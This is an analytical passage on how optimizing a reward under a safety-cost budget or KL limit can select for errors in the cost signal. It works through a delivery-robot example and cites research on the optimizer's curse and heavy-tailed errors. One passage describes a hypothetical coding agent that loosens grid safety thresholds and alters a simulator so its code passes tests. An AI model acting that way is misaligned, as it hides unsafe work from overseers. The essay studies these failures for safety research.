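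Suppose human couriers in the robot's town take the avenue on 70% of trips, the market street on 29% and the back lane on 1%, and average 28.2 minutes. If the robot is told to go as fast as it can with a divergence of at most 0.1 from the couriers' habits, it will use the lane on about 3% of its trips, average 26.8 minutes and cause about 1.6 true near misses per hundred trips. No policy within this limit, even one designed to do harm, could cause more than about 1.65. The limit doesn't rely on a near-miss sensor, so the robot has no sensor blind spot to exploit. However, the robot is barely faster than the couriers, whereas the lane would have taken it 20 minutes.

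The protection depends on the couriers' habits being safe, and distance from the original model is only a rough guide to where a proxy can be trusted. Dai and colleagues compared their method with KL penalties of various strengths, and the penalised models began to over-optimise at shorter distances than their method reached without over-optimising. Some answers close to the original model were already unlike the reward model's training data, while many distant answers were similar to it.

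Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a theoretical argument for limiting distance. They consider a highly capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a proxy reward, fixed in advance by the designer, that depends only on outcomes. They compare it with uninformed policies, which reflect no knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with a randomly initialised network will fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. They define a catastrophe as an expected value below some safety threshold V†, which can be no higher than the value of the best uninformed policy.

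Their first result concerns how much the designer would have to specify. Under their assumptions, a proxy reward that avoids catastrophe must contain at least

(1/p) × D( V† ‖ ε )

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which the agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The number ε is close to zero and reflects how little value results from optimising an arbitrary reward. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities V† and ε. It grows with the information needed to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because most particular outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to describe many safe ones as alternatives. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need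 millions or billions of them.

This first result unrealistically assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same value and gives a bound of the same form, though usually smaller.

They then add a penalty on distance. The agent now chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − D( P ‖ P₀ ),

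where P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies and λ is the optimization pressure. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount, and a value of λ, for which the agent does better than any uninformed policy. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The same agent with no limit on its capabilities would be catastrophic.

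The theorem supports limits on distance but does little to support limits on measured harm. Marklund and colleagues note that a designer can usually patch a reward to exclude any identified failure, but that there are too many possible failures to exclude them all in advance. A cost measure would have to cover the same failures.

The support is limited even for distance. The theorem establishes that a suitable λ and proxy exist, but gives no way to find the right λ for the proxy a designer has. Its starting policies are safe because they are incompetent, whereas developers of language models limit the distance from a pretrained model that is already capable. Marklund and colleagues classify both that practice and stopping training early as ways to restrict what an agent learns about its environment. They say that such restrictions reduce the value the agent can produce, and call finding mitigations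 without this drawback an important open problem.

### What the reward does inside the feasible set

The main reply to the saturation argument is that the reward doesn't saturate. A slack budget puts no pressure on the cost signal, but the agent still searches everything the budget permits for the highest reward. Suppose a town has 1,000 routes, and 900 of them meet the budget, including nine false acceptances. The budget rules out only 100 routes, and a robot maximizing reward then picks the fastest of the remaining 900. If it picked from those 900 at random, it would have a 1% chance of choosing a dangerous route, but because it picks the fastest, it is certain to choose a dangerous one if the fastest is among the nine.

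Arbital describes a problem in which a ban leads to a close substitute for the banned strategy. The post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* applies this problem to an AI instructed to maximise a reward subject to constraints.

Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a coding agent whose code only needs to pass a test. The agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The agent would gain nothing by scoring above a pass, but the reward for fewer outages still gives it enough incentive to corrupt the test.

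A designer could also bound the reward, as titotal proposes. If the operator wanted only an average of 25 minutes or less, the robot would have no reason to look for anything faster. But the back lane, at 20 minutes and one logged near miss, meets both that requirement and the budget, so the designer needs another way to choose among the acceptable policies. titotal relies on the ordinary way of doing a job being easier than the catastrophic way. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO use closeness to the original model to make the choice.

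For the robot, that second rule would pick the acceptable policy that diverges least from the couriers' habits. This policy takes the market street on half the trips, the avenue on 30% and the back lane on 20%. It averages exactly 25 minutes and two logged near misses per hundred trips. Its true harm is 2.3, which is still over the budget but less than half the 5 that the robot would cause by always taking the lane.

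## Whether selecting for reward also selects for errors in the cost

When an agent searches its feasible set for the highest reward, the search can favour options with large negative cost errors, even though the agent takes no account of those errors. Decision analysts know of a similar effect in choices among uncertain estimates, and its size can be calculated in simple models.

### The optimizer's curse

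Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average (unbiased), the highest is usually high partly through luck, so the decision maker should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. With ten options, it is 1.54. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the errors then change which option is chosen less often. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler (2007), who corrected their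 original figure of 0.22 after finding an error in their simulation.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the effect is general. Write v for an option's true value and ṽ for its estimate. Let i* be the option with the highest estimate and i′ the option that is truly best. Then

ṽ(i*) − v(i*) ≥ ṽ(i*) − v(i′) ≥ ṽ(i′) − v(i′).

The first step holds because no true value exceeds v(i′), and the second because no estimate exceeds ṽ(i*). Since i′ doesn't depend on the estimates, the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the disappointment, must therefore average at least zero.

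The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, that the curse makes the optimizer's estimate of the results too optimistic, but doesn't mean its decisions are bad. In the example with three equal options, any choice would have been just as good. A reader of the post recalled a version about costs, in which firms bid for a contract based on estimates. The lowest bidder has very likely underestimated its own cost, and so will probably lose money. Under a safety limit, underestimating a cost can also lead to a bad decision, because it can admit an option that should have been excluded.

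### The same selection under a limit

*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks 2013) extends the effect to any uncertain prospect chosen because its estimate exceeds a threshold. A limit on cost instead admits options whose estimated cost is low, so the cost estimates of admitted options tend to be too low.

A short derivation shows how the reward enters. Suppose the agent takes the highest-reward option whose measured cost, h + e, is at most d, where h is true harm, e is cost error and d is the budget. The errors average zero and are independent of one another and of everything else. Now hold all the rewards and true harms fixed and let only the errors vary. The agent chooses option i when every option with a higher reward is over budget and i itself is within it. The other options' errors settle the first condition. The second requires e_i ≤ d − h_i. When the agent chooses i, the average error of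 i is therefore

E[ e_i | e_i ≤ d − h_i ].

This can't be above zero, because the condition removes only the highest errors. The chosen option's harm therefore tends to be underestimated.

The reward doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only because it influences which option the agent chooses, and therefore the true harm. If that harm is far below the budget, the condition excludes almost no errors and the average underestimate is close to zero. If the harm is above the budget, the underestimate must be at least as large as the excess.

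Suppose the delivery robot's budget is 2 and its sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1. A route with a true harm of 1 measures within budget 84% of the time, and its error in those cases averages −0.29. A route with a true harm of 4 measures within budget only about one time in 44, with an average error of −2.4 when it does. If the town has a hundred routes with a true harm of 4, there is a 90% chance that at least one measures within budget. If they are also the fastest routes in town, the robot will take one of them whenever that happens.

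Overestimates don't balance out underestimates. *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of planning vehicle routes before customer demand is known. Overestimating demand may make the plan wasteful, but underestimating it may make the plan impossible to carry out. Likewise, a sensor that reads too high only slows the robot down.

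An error shared by all options also does more harm under a limit than under a target. Smith and Winkler note that positive correlation between the errors reduces the average disappointment. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. But a limit compares each measured cost with a fixed number, so a shared error doesn't cancel. If rain makes the sensor fail to record one near miss per hundred trips on every route, the ranking of routes by measured cost is unchanged, but a budget of 2 near misses per hundred trips now admits a route that actually has 3.

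### A reward unrelated to harm

In a model of what happens as the search grows, true harm h is normally distributed across options with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so an average option has harm 0 and negative values mean less harm than average. The cost error e is independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.5. The error is fixed for each option, like a blind spot on a particular street, because noise on single trips would average out. The budget is 0, which admits half the options, and the operator intends to allow no true harm above 0. The agent draws n options and takes the one with the highest reward among those within budget.

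In case A, the reward is unrelated to both harm and error, as it would be if travel time depended only on the traffic lights. The winner is then a random member of the feasible set.

The chance of a false acceptance can be found geometrically. The error is 0.5z, where h and z are independent and both have a standard deviation of 1. A plot of h against z is a cloud that is equally dense in every direction. The feasible options, with h + 0.5z at or below 0, fill half of the plane. The false acceptances are the feasible options with h above 0. They fill a wedge with an angle of arctan(0.5), or 26.6 degrees, so their share of the feasible options is 26.6/180, about 15%.

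The number of options searched, n, doesn't enter the calculation, apart from the small chance that none of them is feasible. An agent that searches a million options finds a much faster route than one that searches ten, at the same 15% risk. In both searches, true harm averages −0.71 and the error averages −0.18. Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart unavoidable for any inexact measure. It occurs here too, but it comes entirely from the budget's cut-off and stays the same size however many options the agent searches.

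### A reward that rises with harm

Case B is the opposite extreme, in which the reward equals the harm (r = h), as it would for a robot that gains speed only by passing closer to people. The winner is then the most harmful option that the cost signal allows.

Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An option with harm t is within budget if its error is at most −t, which has probability Φ(−t/σ), or Φ(−2t) here. The probability that a randomly drawn option is within budget and has harm above x is therefore

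p(x) = ∫ φ(t) Φ(−2t) dt, integrated from x to infinity.

The winner's harm is below x only if none of the n options falls in that region, which has probability (1 − p(x))^n. At the median, this probability is one half, so p(x) is about 0.69/n, or 0.0069 for n = 100. Numerical integration gives p(0.6) = 0.0080 and p(0.7) = 0.0049, so the median lies between 0.6 and 0.7, at 0.63. The other values in the table come from the same calculation. The last two columns are averages over feasible options whose harm equals the median.

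| Options searched | Median harm with no budget | Median harm with the budget | Measured cost | Cost error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.46 | 0.63 | −0.24 | −0.87 |
| 10,000 | 3.81 | 1.35 | −0.15 | −1.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.83 | 1.86 | −0.12 | −1.98 |

The selected option's measured cost is always within budget, but its true harm keeps rising as the number of options grows. With 100 or more options, the selected option is almost certain to be one that the safety constraint wrongly accepted.

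The growth has no upper limit. An option with harm x that only just meets the budget needs an error of −x. Leaving out constants, the density of that combination is

exp(−x²/2) × exp(−x²/(2σ²)) = exp( −x²(1 + σ²)/(2σ²) ).

A search through n options can be expected to turn up combinations with a probability of around 1/n. Setting the expression equal to 1/n and solving for x gives

x ≈ √( 2 ln(n) σ²/(1 + σ²) ).

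*Rates of convergence of extremes from skew normal samples* (Liao, Peng and colleagues, 2012) derives the exact version. In case B, harm within the feasible set follows a skew normal distribution, a bell curve that leans to one side, and the paper's formula for the distribution's largest values starts with this term. The term alone is too high at realistic search sizes. For a million options it gives 2.35, while the true median is 1.86. The paper's correction brings the estimate down to 1.88.

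Without a budget, the same argument gives √(2 ln n). The budget therefore multiplies the long-run growth by √(σ²/(1 + σ²)). This factor is 0.45 for this sensor, would be 0.24 if the sensor's errors were half as large, and is zero only if the sensor is perfect.

Slowing the growth still helps a lot. The agent has to search about 4.4 million options to reach a median harm of 2 with the budget, compared with about 30 without it. With the budget, an agent that can try only a few hundred options will usually stay below a harm of 1. These figures assume normally distributed errors, which make an error of four standard deviations extremely rare. If the errors were heavy-tailed, the agent would find one that large after searching far fewer options.

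In the error column, the chosen option's error in the cost signal averages zero if the agent maximises harm with no budget, because the error plays no part in the choice. With a budget but a reward unrelated to harm, as in case A, it averages −0.18. With a budget, a reward that favours harm and a million options, it averages about −2. Under a budget, a harmful option can be chosen only if its error hides the harm, so a reward that favours harm also selects for error.

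### Rewards partly related to harm

Most real rewards fall between these extremes. Some fast routes are fast because they pass close to people, and others because they have no traffic lights. In the model, one can write

r = ρh + √(1 − ρ²) w,

where w is everything else that makes an option rewarding, a standard normal variable independent of harm and error, and ρ is the correlation between reward and harm. Case A has ρ = 0 and case B has ρ = 1.

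With ρ = 0.5, a winner with the median reward has an average harm of −0.21 and a 37% chance of being a false acceptance after a search of 100 options. After a search of a million, its average harm is +0.21 and the chance of false acceptance is 68%. Without the budget, average harm would have been about 1.2 after 100 options and 2.4 after a million. So the budget removes most of the harm, but it protects less as the search grows.

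For any positive ρ, the winner's harm eventually grows in proportion to √(2 ln n), by the factor

ρv / √( 1 − (1 − v)ρ² ), where v = σ²/(1 + σ²).

For this sensor v is 0.2, so the factor is 0.45 at ρ = 1, 0.11 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.02 at ρ = 0.1. At ρ = 0.1, searching a million options brings the winner's average harm only to −0.50, compared with −0.71 in case A. A weak relation between reward and harm therefore adds little harm when errors are normally distributed. If ρ is negative, the most rewarding options are also the safest, so more search makes the winner safer.

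Designers usually add a cost signal because they expect the reward to favour harm. For example, few operators would fit a near-miss sensor to a robot whose fastest routes were also its safest. The situations in which people rely on a cost budget are therefore probably closer to case B than a random pairing of reward and harm would be.

A reward can also be related to the error without being related to harm. For example, narrow lanes might be fast and block the sensor's view but be no more dangerous than other streets. In the extreme case, r = −e, the chosen option has a very negative error, so almost any level of harm fits within the budget. The share of false acceptances is about 44% at n = 100 and approaches 50% as n grows, which is how often the agent would choose an option with harm above 0 if there were no budget. The search makes the budget useless but doesn't favor harmful options,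 so average harm approaches zero.

### At the edge of the budget

The risk in case A averages 15%, but it is much higher for options close to the budget than for options well within it. Given a measured cost of m, true harm in the model is normally distributed with mean 0.8m and standard deviation 0.45. The chance that true harm is above 0 is 4% at a measured cost of −1 and 19% at −0.5. It reaches 50% at the budget of 0, where no unused budget is left to absorb an underestimate of harm.

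An active constraint keeps the agent at the boundary of the feasible set. In *Validating Optimization with Uncertain Constraints*, Lam and Qian (2019) consider a planner who estimates a constraint from limited data and then treats the estimate as exact. If the true best solution lies on the boundary, the planner's solution will violate the real constraint with a probability of about one half. They note that this may not happen if the best solution lies in the interior, but the planner doesn't know in advance which case applies.

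In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) found similar rates with learned constraints. They trained models to predict whether a design would meet a requirement in three simulated engineering problems: a methane reactor, a chemical plant and the water network of Hanoi. They had an optimizer minimise many objectives, for example with different prices, subject to the learned constraint, and checked each solution with the simulator. The solutions violated the true constraint for 49% of the objectives in the reactor, 37% in the plant and 51% in the water network.

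Thind and colleagues also added a safety margin calibrated to cover the model's error on about 90% of randomly chosen designs. It also covered about that share of new random designs, but the violation rates barely changed, at 49%, 35% and 49%. In further tests on the reactor and the plant, the margin covered the error on at least 89% of random designs in each of 30 runs. Among the optimizer's solutions, coverage was below 90% in 26 of those runs, and it fell to 17% in the worst run.

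Being near the boundary only partly explains why the margin failed to cover some of the optimizer's solutions. The researchers also tested random designs that were as close to the boundary as those solutions. In almost every run, the margin covered the optimizer's solutions 12 to 70 percentage points less often than it covered the random designs. Optimizing the objective had led the search towards parts of the boundary where the learned constraint was too lenient. When the researchers added a penalty that pulled the optimizer towards a safe point inside the feasible set, coverage rose to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

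They also prove that good coverage of random options guarantees nothing about the chosen one. For example, let v be the danger in front of the robot and u the danger at its side, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. True harm is u + v and must not exceed 1, but the sensor measures only v, so the error is −u. The operator adds a margin q, chosen to cover the error on, say, 90% of random options, so the robot can go up to v = 1 − q. Suppose every reward favours a larger v, so the robot always goes to that limit. If the reward also favours a small u, the robot picks u = 0 and is safe, but if it favours a large u, the robot picks u = 1 and violates the true limit. Depending on how often each kind of reward occurs, the violation rate can be anything from 0% to 100% with the same sensor, margin and coverage.

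Good average accuracy isn't enough either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated, and its designers have used randomised data and separate samples for fitting and evaluation. The option the model ranks highest still has no benefit, because the model is wrong about exactly the option the optimizer picks. This example concerns a predicted benefit, and Thind and colleagues' result is the counterpart for a constraint.

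### Minimising the measured cost

In the normal model, the instruction "make the measured cost as low as possible" poses little danger, even though it puts the most direct pressure on the cost signal. If the agent takes the option with the lowest measured cost and ignores the reward, its expected true harm is 1/(1 + σ²) of the measured cost, or 80%. This is the fixed rate that Gao and colleagues derived for rewards. With 100 options, the median winner has a measured cost of −2.75, of which −2.20 is true harm and −0.55 is error. With a million, the figures are −5.40, −4.32 and −1.08. The search selects considerably for error, but searching more options still makes the winner safer. With just 100 options, the median winner has less than a one-in-a-million chance of true harm above 0.

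The Lagrange multiplier explains why case B turns out so differently. In a very large search, loosening the budget by a small amount raises the best available reward by 1/(1 + σ²) of that amount, so the multiplier is 0.8. The agent then acts as if it were maximising

h − 0.8(h + e) = 0.2h − 0.8e.

An agent that only minimises measured cost, h + e, gains equally from less harm (h) and from a more negative error (e). Harm varies twice as much across options as error does, so most of the reduction in measured cost is a real reduction in harm. In case B, the reward more than cancels the gain from reducing harm, so the agent does slightly better by causing more harm. It still gains 0.8 for every unit of harm that the cost signal fails to record.

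## Whether the search leaves the region where the cost is accurate

The normal model assumes that a cost signal's errors follow the same pattern everywhere. Real sensors and learned models are usually accurate under the conditions they were built and tested for, but can be far off elsewhere. An agent that searches widely for reward may end up in those other conditions, which is how extremal Goodhart would affect a cost.

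### Too simple a measure, or a change of regime

A measure can fail in unusual conditions because it is too simple. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a polynomial whose degree is too low, so it fits the observed range but fails outside it. The delivery robot's sensor could have this fault. Suppose it logs a near miss whenever somebody comes within half a metre, and the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second the robot needs 25 centimetres to stop, so half a metre is a reasonable threshold. At 3 metres per second it needs 2.25 metres, so it can endanger people at distances where the sensor logs nothing. A robot rewarded for quick trips will go faster than the one the operator tested.

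A cost model that scores text can fail in the same way. If its training examples of harm are all in plain English, it may learn to detect certain words, and a harmful message in cipher would contain none of them. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimization of a reward moves a model towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covers, where superficial features dominate the score. Dai and colleagues' reward models were similarly unreliable on unfamiliar tokens.

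The robot's sensor could also become inaccurate in new conditions, like the wind gauge in a storm. Suppose it needs a few seconds to reset after each alarm. That makes no difference on a quiet street, where near misses come one at a time. But on a route through a fairground, the robot runs into a dense crowd on six trips in a hundred, and each time it comes too close to seven people before the sensor resets. The true harm over a hundred trips is 42 near misses, and the sensor logs 6.

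If each route had to meet the budget of 2, a reading of 6 would still rule out the fairground route. But if only the average has to meet it, the robot can cross the fairground on a fifth of its trips and take the avenue, with its one near miss, on the rest. The measured average is then 2, while the true average is 9.2.

### The tail of the error

How much selection it takes to run into such failures depends on how common very large errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a measure M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an independent error. They keep only the options in the top share α by measured value and ask how well M tracks G among them. If ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal, the correlation between M and G across all options is ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²).

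If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation among the selected options is approximately

1 / ( ε √(2 ln(1/α)) )

when α is very small. It goes to zero, but extremely slowly, because α enters only through the square root of a logarithm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider M a sound guide as long as α stays above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). With an overall correlation of 0.99, that allows selection down to about one option in 50 billion.

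Power-law errors behave differently. Suppose the error's density falls off as x^(−β), with β above 3, and the goal lies between 0 and 1. Errors larger than x then average x(β − 1)/(β − 2), so the further out a threshold is, the further beyond it the typical error lands. An option with true value g passes a high threshold m only if its error is at least m − g. Among the options that pass, those with true value g therefore have an average measured value of

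m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

A worse option needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and larger errors overshoot it by more, so the highest measured values tend to belong to worse options. Stricter selection then lowers the expected goal value until it falls back to the average over all options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart effect. They call the effect weak when further selection no longer helps but does no harm, as with exponential errors, which overshoot every high threshold by the same average amount.

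With power-law errors and a bounded goal, the trouble can start once α, the fraction selected, is about as small as ε. As a rule of thumb, then, the smallest safe fraction is α = √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. The limit is about the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9 and about the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of about 0.99995.

The rule is too pessimistic when the goal also has a power-law tail. If the error's tail is lighter than the goal's, M becomes an almost perfect guide among the top options. If the error's tail is heavier, selection eventually does harm, but in one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples the harm began only when selecting about one option in 4 million, even though ε was 1/256.

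For a cost, G is safety (minus the true harm) and ξ is the amount by which the signal underestimates harm, so the frequency of very large underestimates matters. A near-miss count can't go below zero, so the sensor can't miss more near misses than there are, and its underestimates can have a heavy tail only if harm has one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly suggest that when a measure has no long tail of its own, the error's tail is essentially the goal's tail on the bad side. They call this speculative because the goal and the error would no longer be independent.

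### When the error depends on the harm

It is hard to defend the assumption that a cost's error is independent of the true danger, since a crowd both raises the danger and confuses the sensor. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that dependence can make the outcome far worse. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is worse. Selecting for ever higher values of the measure then lowers the expected goal without limit. Similarly, a near-miss sensor could be right on average at every level of danger, yet a very strict budget might favour the most dangerous streets.

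Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption of independence altogether. They add a "benign" outcome, in which M stops correlating with G among the selected options but G keeps rising anyway. This is what happens when the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. Each further unit of the measure then brings

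(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

units of the goal, where a is the variance of the goal, b that of the error and c their covariance. The result is reassuring for a fairly good sensor. For a sensor whose errors vary more than the harm does, the same expression can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each unit by which the budget tightens raises true harm by about a quarter of a unit.

In their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur together with low values of the goal. Selection drives the goal's value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. An operator who somehow knew how heavy the tail was would still need to know where the large errors fall.

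### Picking at random among acceptable options

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about thresholds that also apply to budgets. In both, an option is accepted only if X + V is at least t, where V is its true value and X is an independent error. The paper notes that this could model a satisficing agent, which takes a random acceptable action instead of looking for the best one.

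Suppose first that X is heavy-tailed and that V has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail. Then, as t rises,

E[ V | X + V ≥ t ] → E[V].

Nearly every option that passes a very high threshold does so because of one enormous error, which carries no information about V, so the accepted options are on average no better than the rest. If the tail of the error X instead shrinks faster than any exponential, and V has no upper bound, the average V among accepted options grows without limit as the threshold rises.

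Kwa and colleagues add an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V, but isn't independent of V. V is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Passing a high threshold then almost always requires a large error, which only options in that range can have, so the average V of the options that pass returns to zero.

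A stricter budget corresponds to a higher t. Suppose the normal model's sensor, with its error of 0.5, also has dead spots. It registers nothing on a random 1% of options, and these always count as within budget. With a budget of 0, an agent that picks at random among the admitted options causes an average harm of −0.70. Tightening the budget to −2 lowers the average harm to −1.54. Tightening it to −4 raises it to −0.06, almost the same as with no budget, because 98% of the options still admitted are dead spots.

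### The harsher selection by reward

Most budgets are lax by these standards. A budget that admits nine in ten options is far from the dangerous range under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule, even at a correlation of 0.9. But an agent that maximises reward then picks a single option from all those admitted, a much stricter selection.

The rule of thumb doesn't cover this step, because the agent ranks the routes by reward, not measured cost. As in the normal model, the damage depends on whether the reward rises with harm. The table repeats the earlier calculation for a reward equal to the harm, with the dead spots added, and again gives the median harm of the chosen option.

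| Options searched | No budget | Budget, normal errors | Budget, normal errors and 1% dead spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.46 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 3.81 | 1.35 | 2.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.83 | 1.86 | 3.81 |

There is only about one dead spot among a hundred options, and it hardly matters. There are about 10,000 among a million, and the agent takes the most harmful of them, as if it had searched 10,000 options with no budget. An inspector who tried the sensor on 50 random options would have a 60% chance of finding no dead spot, so the fault is also easy to overlook. In less extreme cases the result also depends on how high the rewards are among the safe and unsafe options admitted, as *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) finds for language models.

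Dead spots are an abrupt failure, whereas errors that merely have heavier tails than the normal distribution grow more gradually with the number of options. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate for this growth. It considers tails that shrink like exp(−x^θ), where θ = 2 is like the normal case, θ = 1 is exponential and anything below 1 is heavy-tailed. The largest of n such errors grows like (ln n)^(1/θ). Increasing the number of options from a hundred to a million triples ln n, so the largest error grows by a factor of about 1.7 at θ = 2, 3 at θ = 1 and 9 at θ = 0.5.

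### Whether real errors are heavy-tailed

The available measurements come from reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined how two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and how the larger one scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The distributions looked light-tailed, except for an ambiguous result when the larger model scored random tokens. They also used an optimizer to look for token sequences with very high scores, but the scores it found were too low and the sequences too improbable to matter. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as often roughly light-tailed, at least on prompts like those in their training data.

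This is mildly encouraging for learned costs of a similar design, but light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think the errors of reward models probably depend on the true value. This is how they explain the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold score, which light-tailed, independent errors would not cause. A sample of ordinary text also gives little information about text unlike it.

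Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can settle the matter in advance. To know the error's tail, developers would have to know the true goal, which they can't write down, so they can't locate the point at which more optimization starts to do harm. They regard the strong effect as a plausible default, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the measure leaves open. Their argument concerns general-purpose AI and the whole of human preferences. It applies less to the robot, since the operator can walk behind it and count. It applies to a cost such as "harmful text", where people disagree about the true value, nearly as much as it does to a reward.

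### Bounded scores and small deviations

The saturation argument for limits has a problem if errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider a developer who maximises a bounded function of the average reward, minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the base model. Once the average reward is high, raising it further adds almost nothing to the bounded function, so the agent gains most by bringing the divergence close to zero. It can do this and keep the average high by behaving like the base model nearly all the time and occasionally producing an output with an enormous error in its reward. The agent's true value is then about the same as the base model's.

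Bounding each reward prevents this, because no single output can then count for so much. A near-miss count already has a lower bound. A trip can't have fewer than zero near misses, so a rare, extremely low reading can't make up for many high ones. A learned cost with no lower limit lacks this protection.

Limits on distance from ordinary behaviour are also weaker when harm itself is heavy-tailed. Suppose that under ordinary behaviour the chance of a trip causing harm above x is 1/x², so that harm exceeds 1,000 on one trip in a million. A policy that makes this happen on 1% of trips raises average harm by about 20, yet its KL divergence from ordinary behaviour is only about 0.08, within the limit of 0.1 that kept the robot's harm low. A policy that instead causes harm above a million on one trip in 100,000 raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.00015. Kwa and colleagues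 prove that, for any heavy-tailed distribution, a policy can raise the average by any amount while keeping the divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more severely. The version of order 2 is

D₂(π ‖ π₀) = ln Σ π(a)² / π₀(a).

Both policies just described have a divergence of about 4.6 on this measure, so a limit of 0.1 would exclude them. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind keeps the average finite for tails that shrink like exp(−x^θ), including heavy tails of that form.

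### Ordinary low costs and unusual high rewards

A cost may cause less extremal trouble than a reward because low costs are often ordinary. Most of the couriers' trips presumably involve no near miss, so the lowest readings come mainly from the streets and speeds at which the sensor has been tested most. An agent that cared only about its near-miss count would probably stay on quiet streets or stay parked. Very high rewards, unlike low costs, are rare by definition. A budget's selectivity is also limited because the count can't go below zero. If 40% of routes log no near misses, even a budget of zero admits 40% of routes, and most of these may be safe. Dead spots came to dominate in the earlier calculation only because the budget could keep tightening until it excluded the ordinary options.

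The robot, however, searches for routes that are unusually fast and also get a low cost reading. If such a route were an ordinary one, the couriers would probably already be using it. Engineers who optimise over learned constraints have the same problem, even when no AI agent is involved. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, explain that optimisation algorithms look for extreme points and so systematically exploit even small errors in the learned constraint.

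Many cost signals also underestimate the cost in unfamiliar situations. If a sensor doesn't work in some place, it records no hazards there, so the place looks safe. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) warns that reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset can also underestimate costs. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) tries to counter this by deliberately overestimating the cost of unsafe actions and of actions unlike those in the data.

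The argument that the search leaves the region where the cost is accurate seems stronger to me for an agent with many options, but only if its reward favours unfamiliar behaviour. The reward determines where the agent goes, and the fact that low-cost behaviour tends to be ordinary helps little once the agent has moved away from ordinary behaviour.

Designers can also stop the agent from leaving the region where the cost is accurate. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) restricts solutions to the convex hull of the observed data, the smallest convex region that contains all the data points, so that the learned constraint never extrapolates. *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) found that only a few papers on optimising over predictive models had noted the need for such a restriction.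 A convex hull can still include large areas with no data. If the operator has tested the sensor in the north and south of the town, the hull includes every untested lane in between.

At each step, the method in *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil, 2026) fits a simple model of the constraint to data near the current solution and stays within the hull of those data points. The model can be badly wrong farther away without affecting the step, because the search doesn't go there. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, the true constraint value had to be zero or less, and the first three steps gave 0.141, 0.032 and 0.020. The search stayed where it had data and came close to the true optimum, but all three solutions were slightly over the limit.

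## Evidence from searching under a learned safety filter

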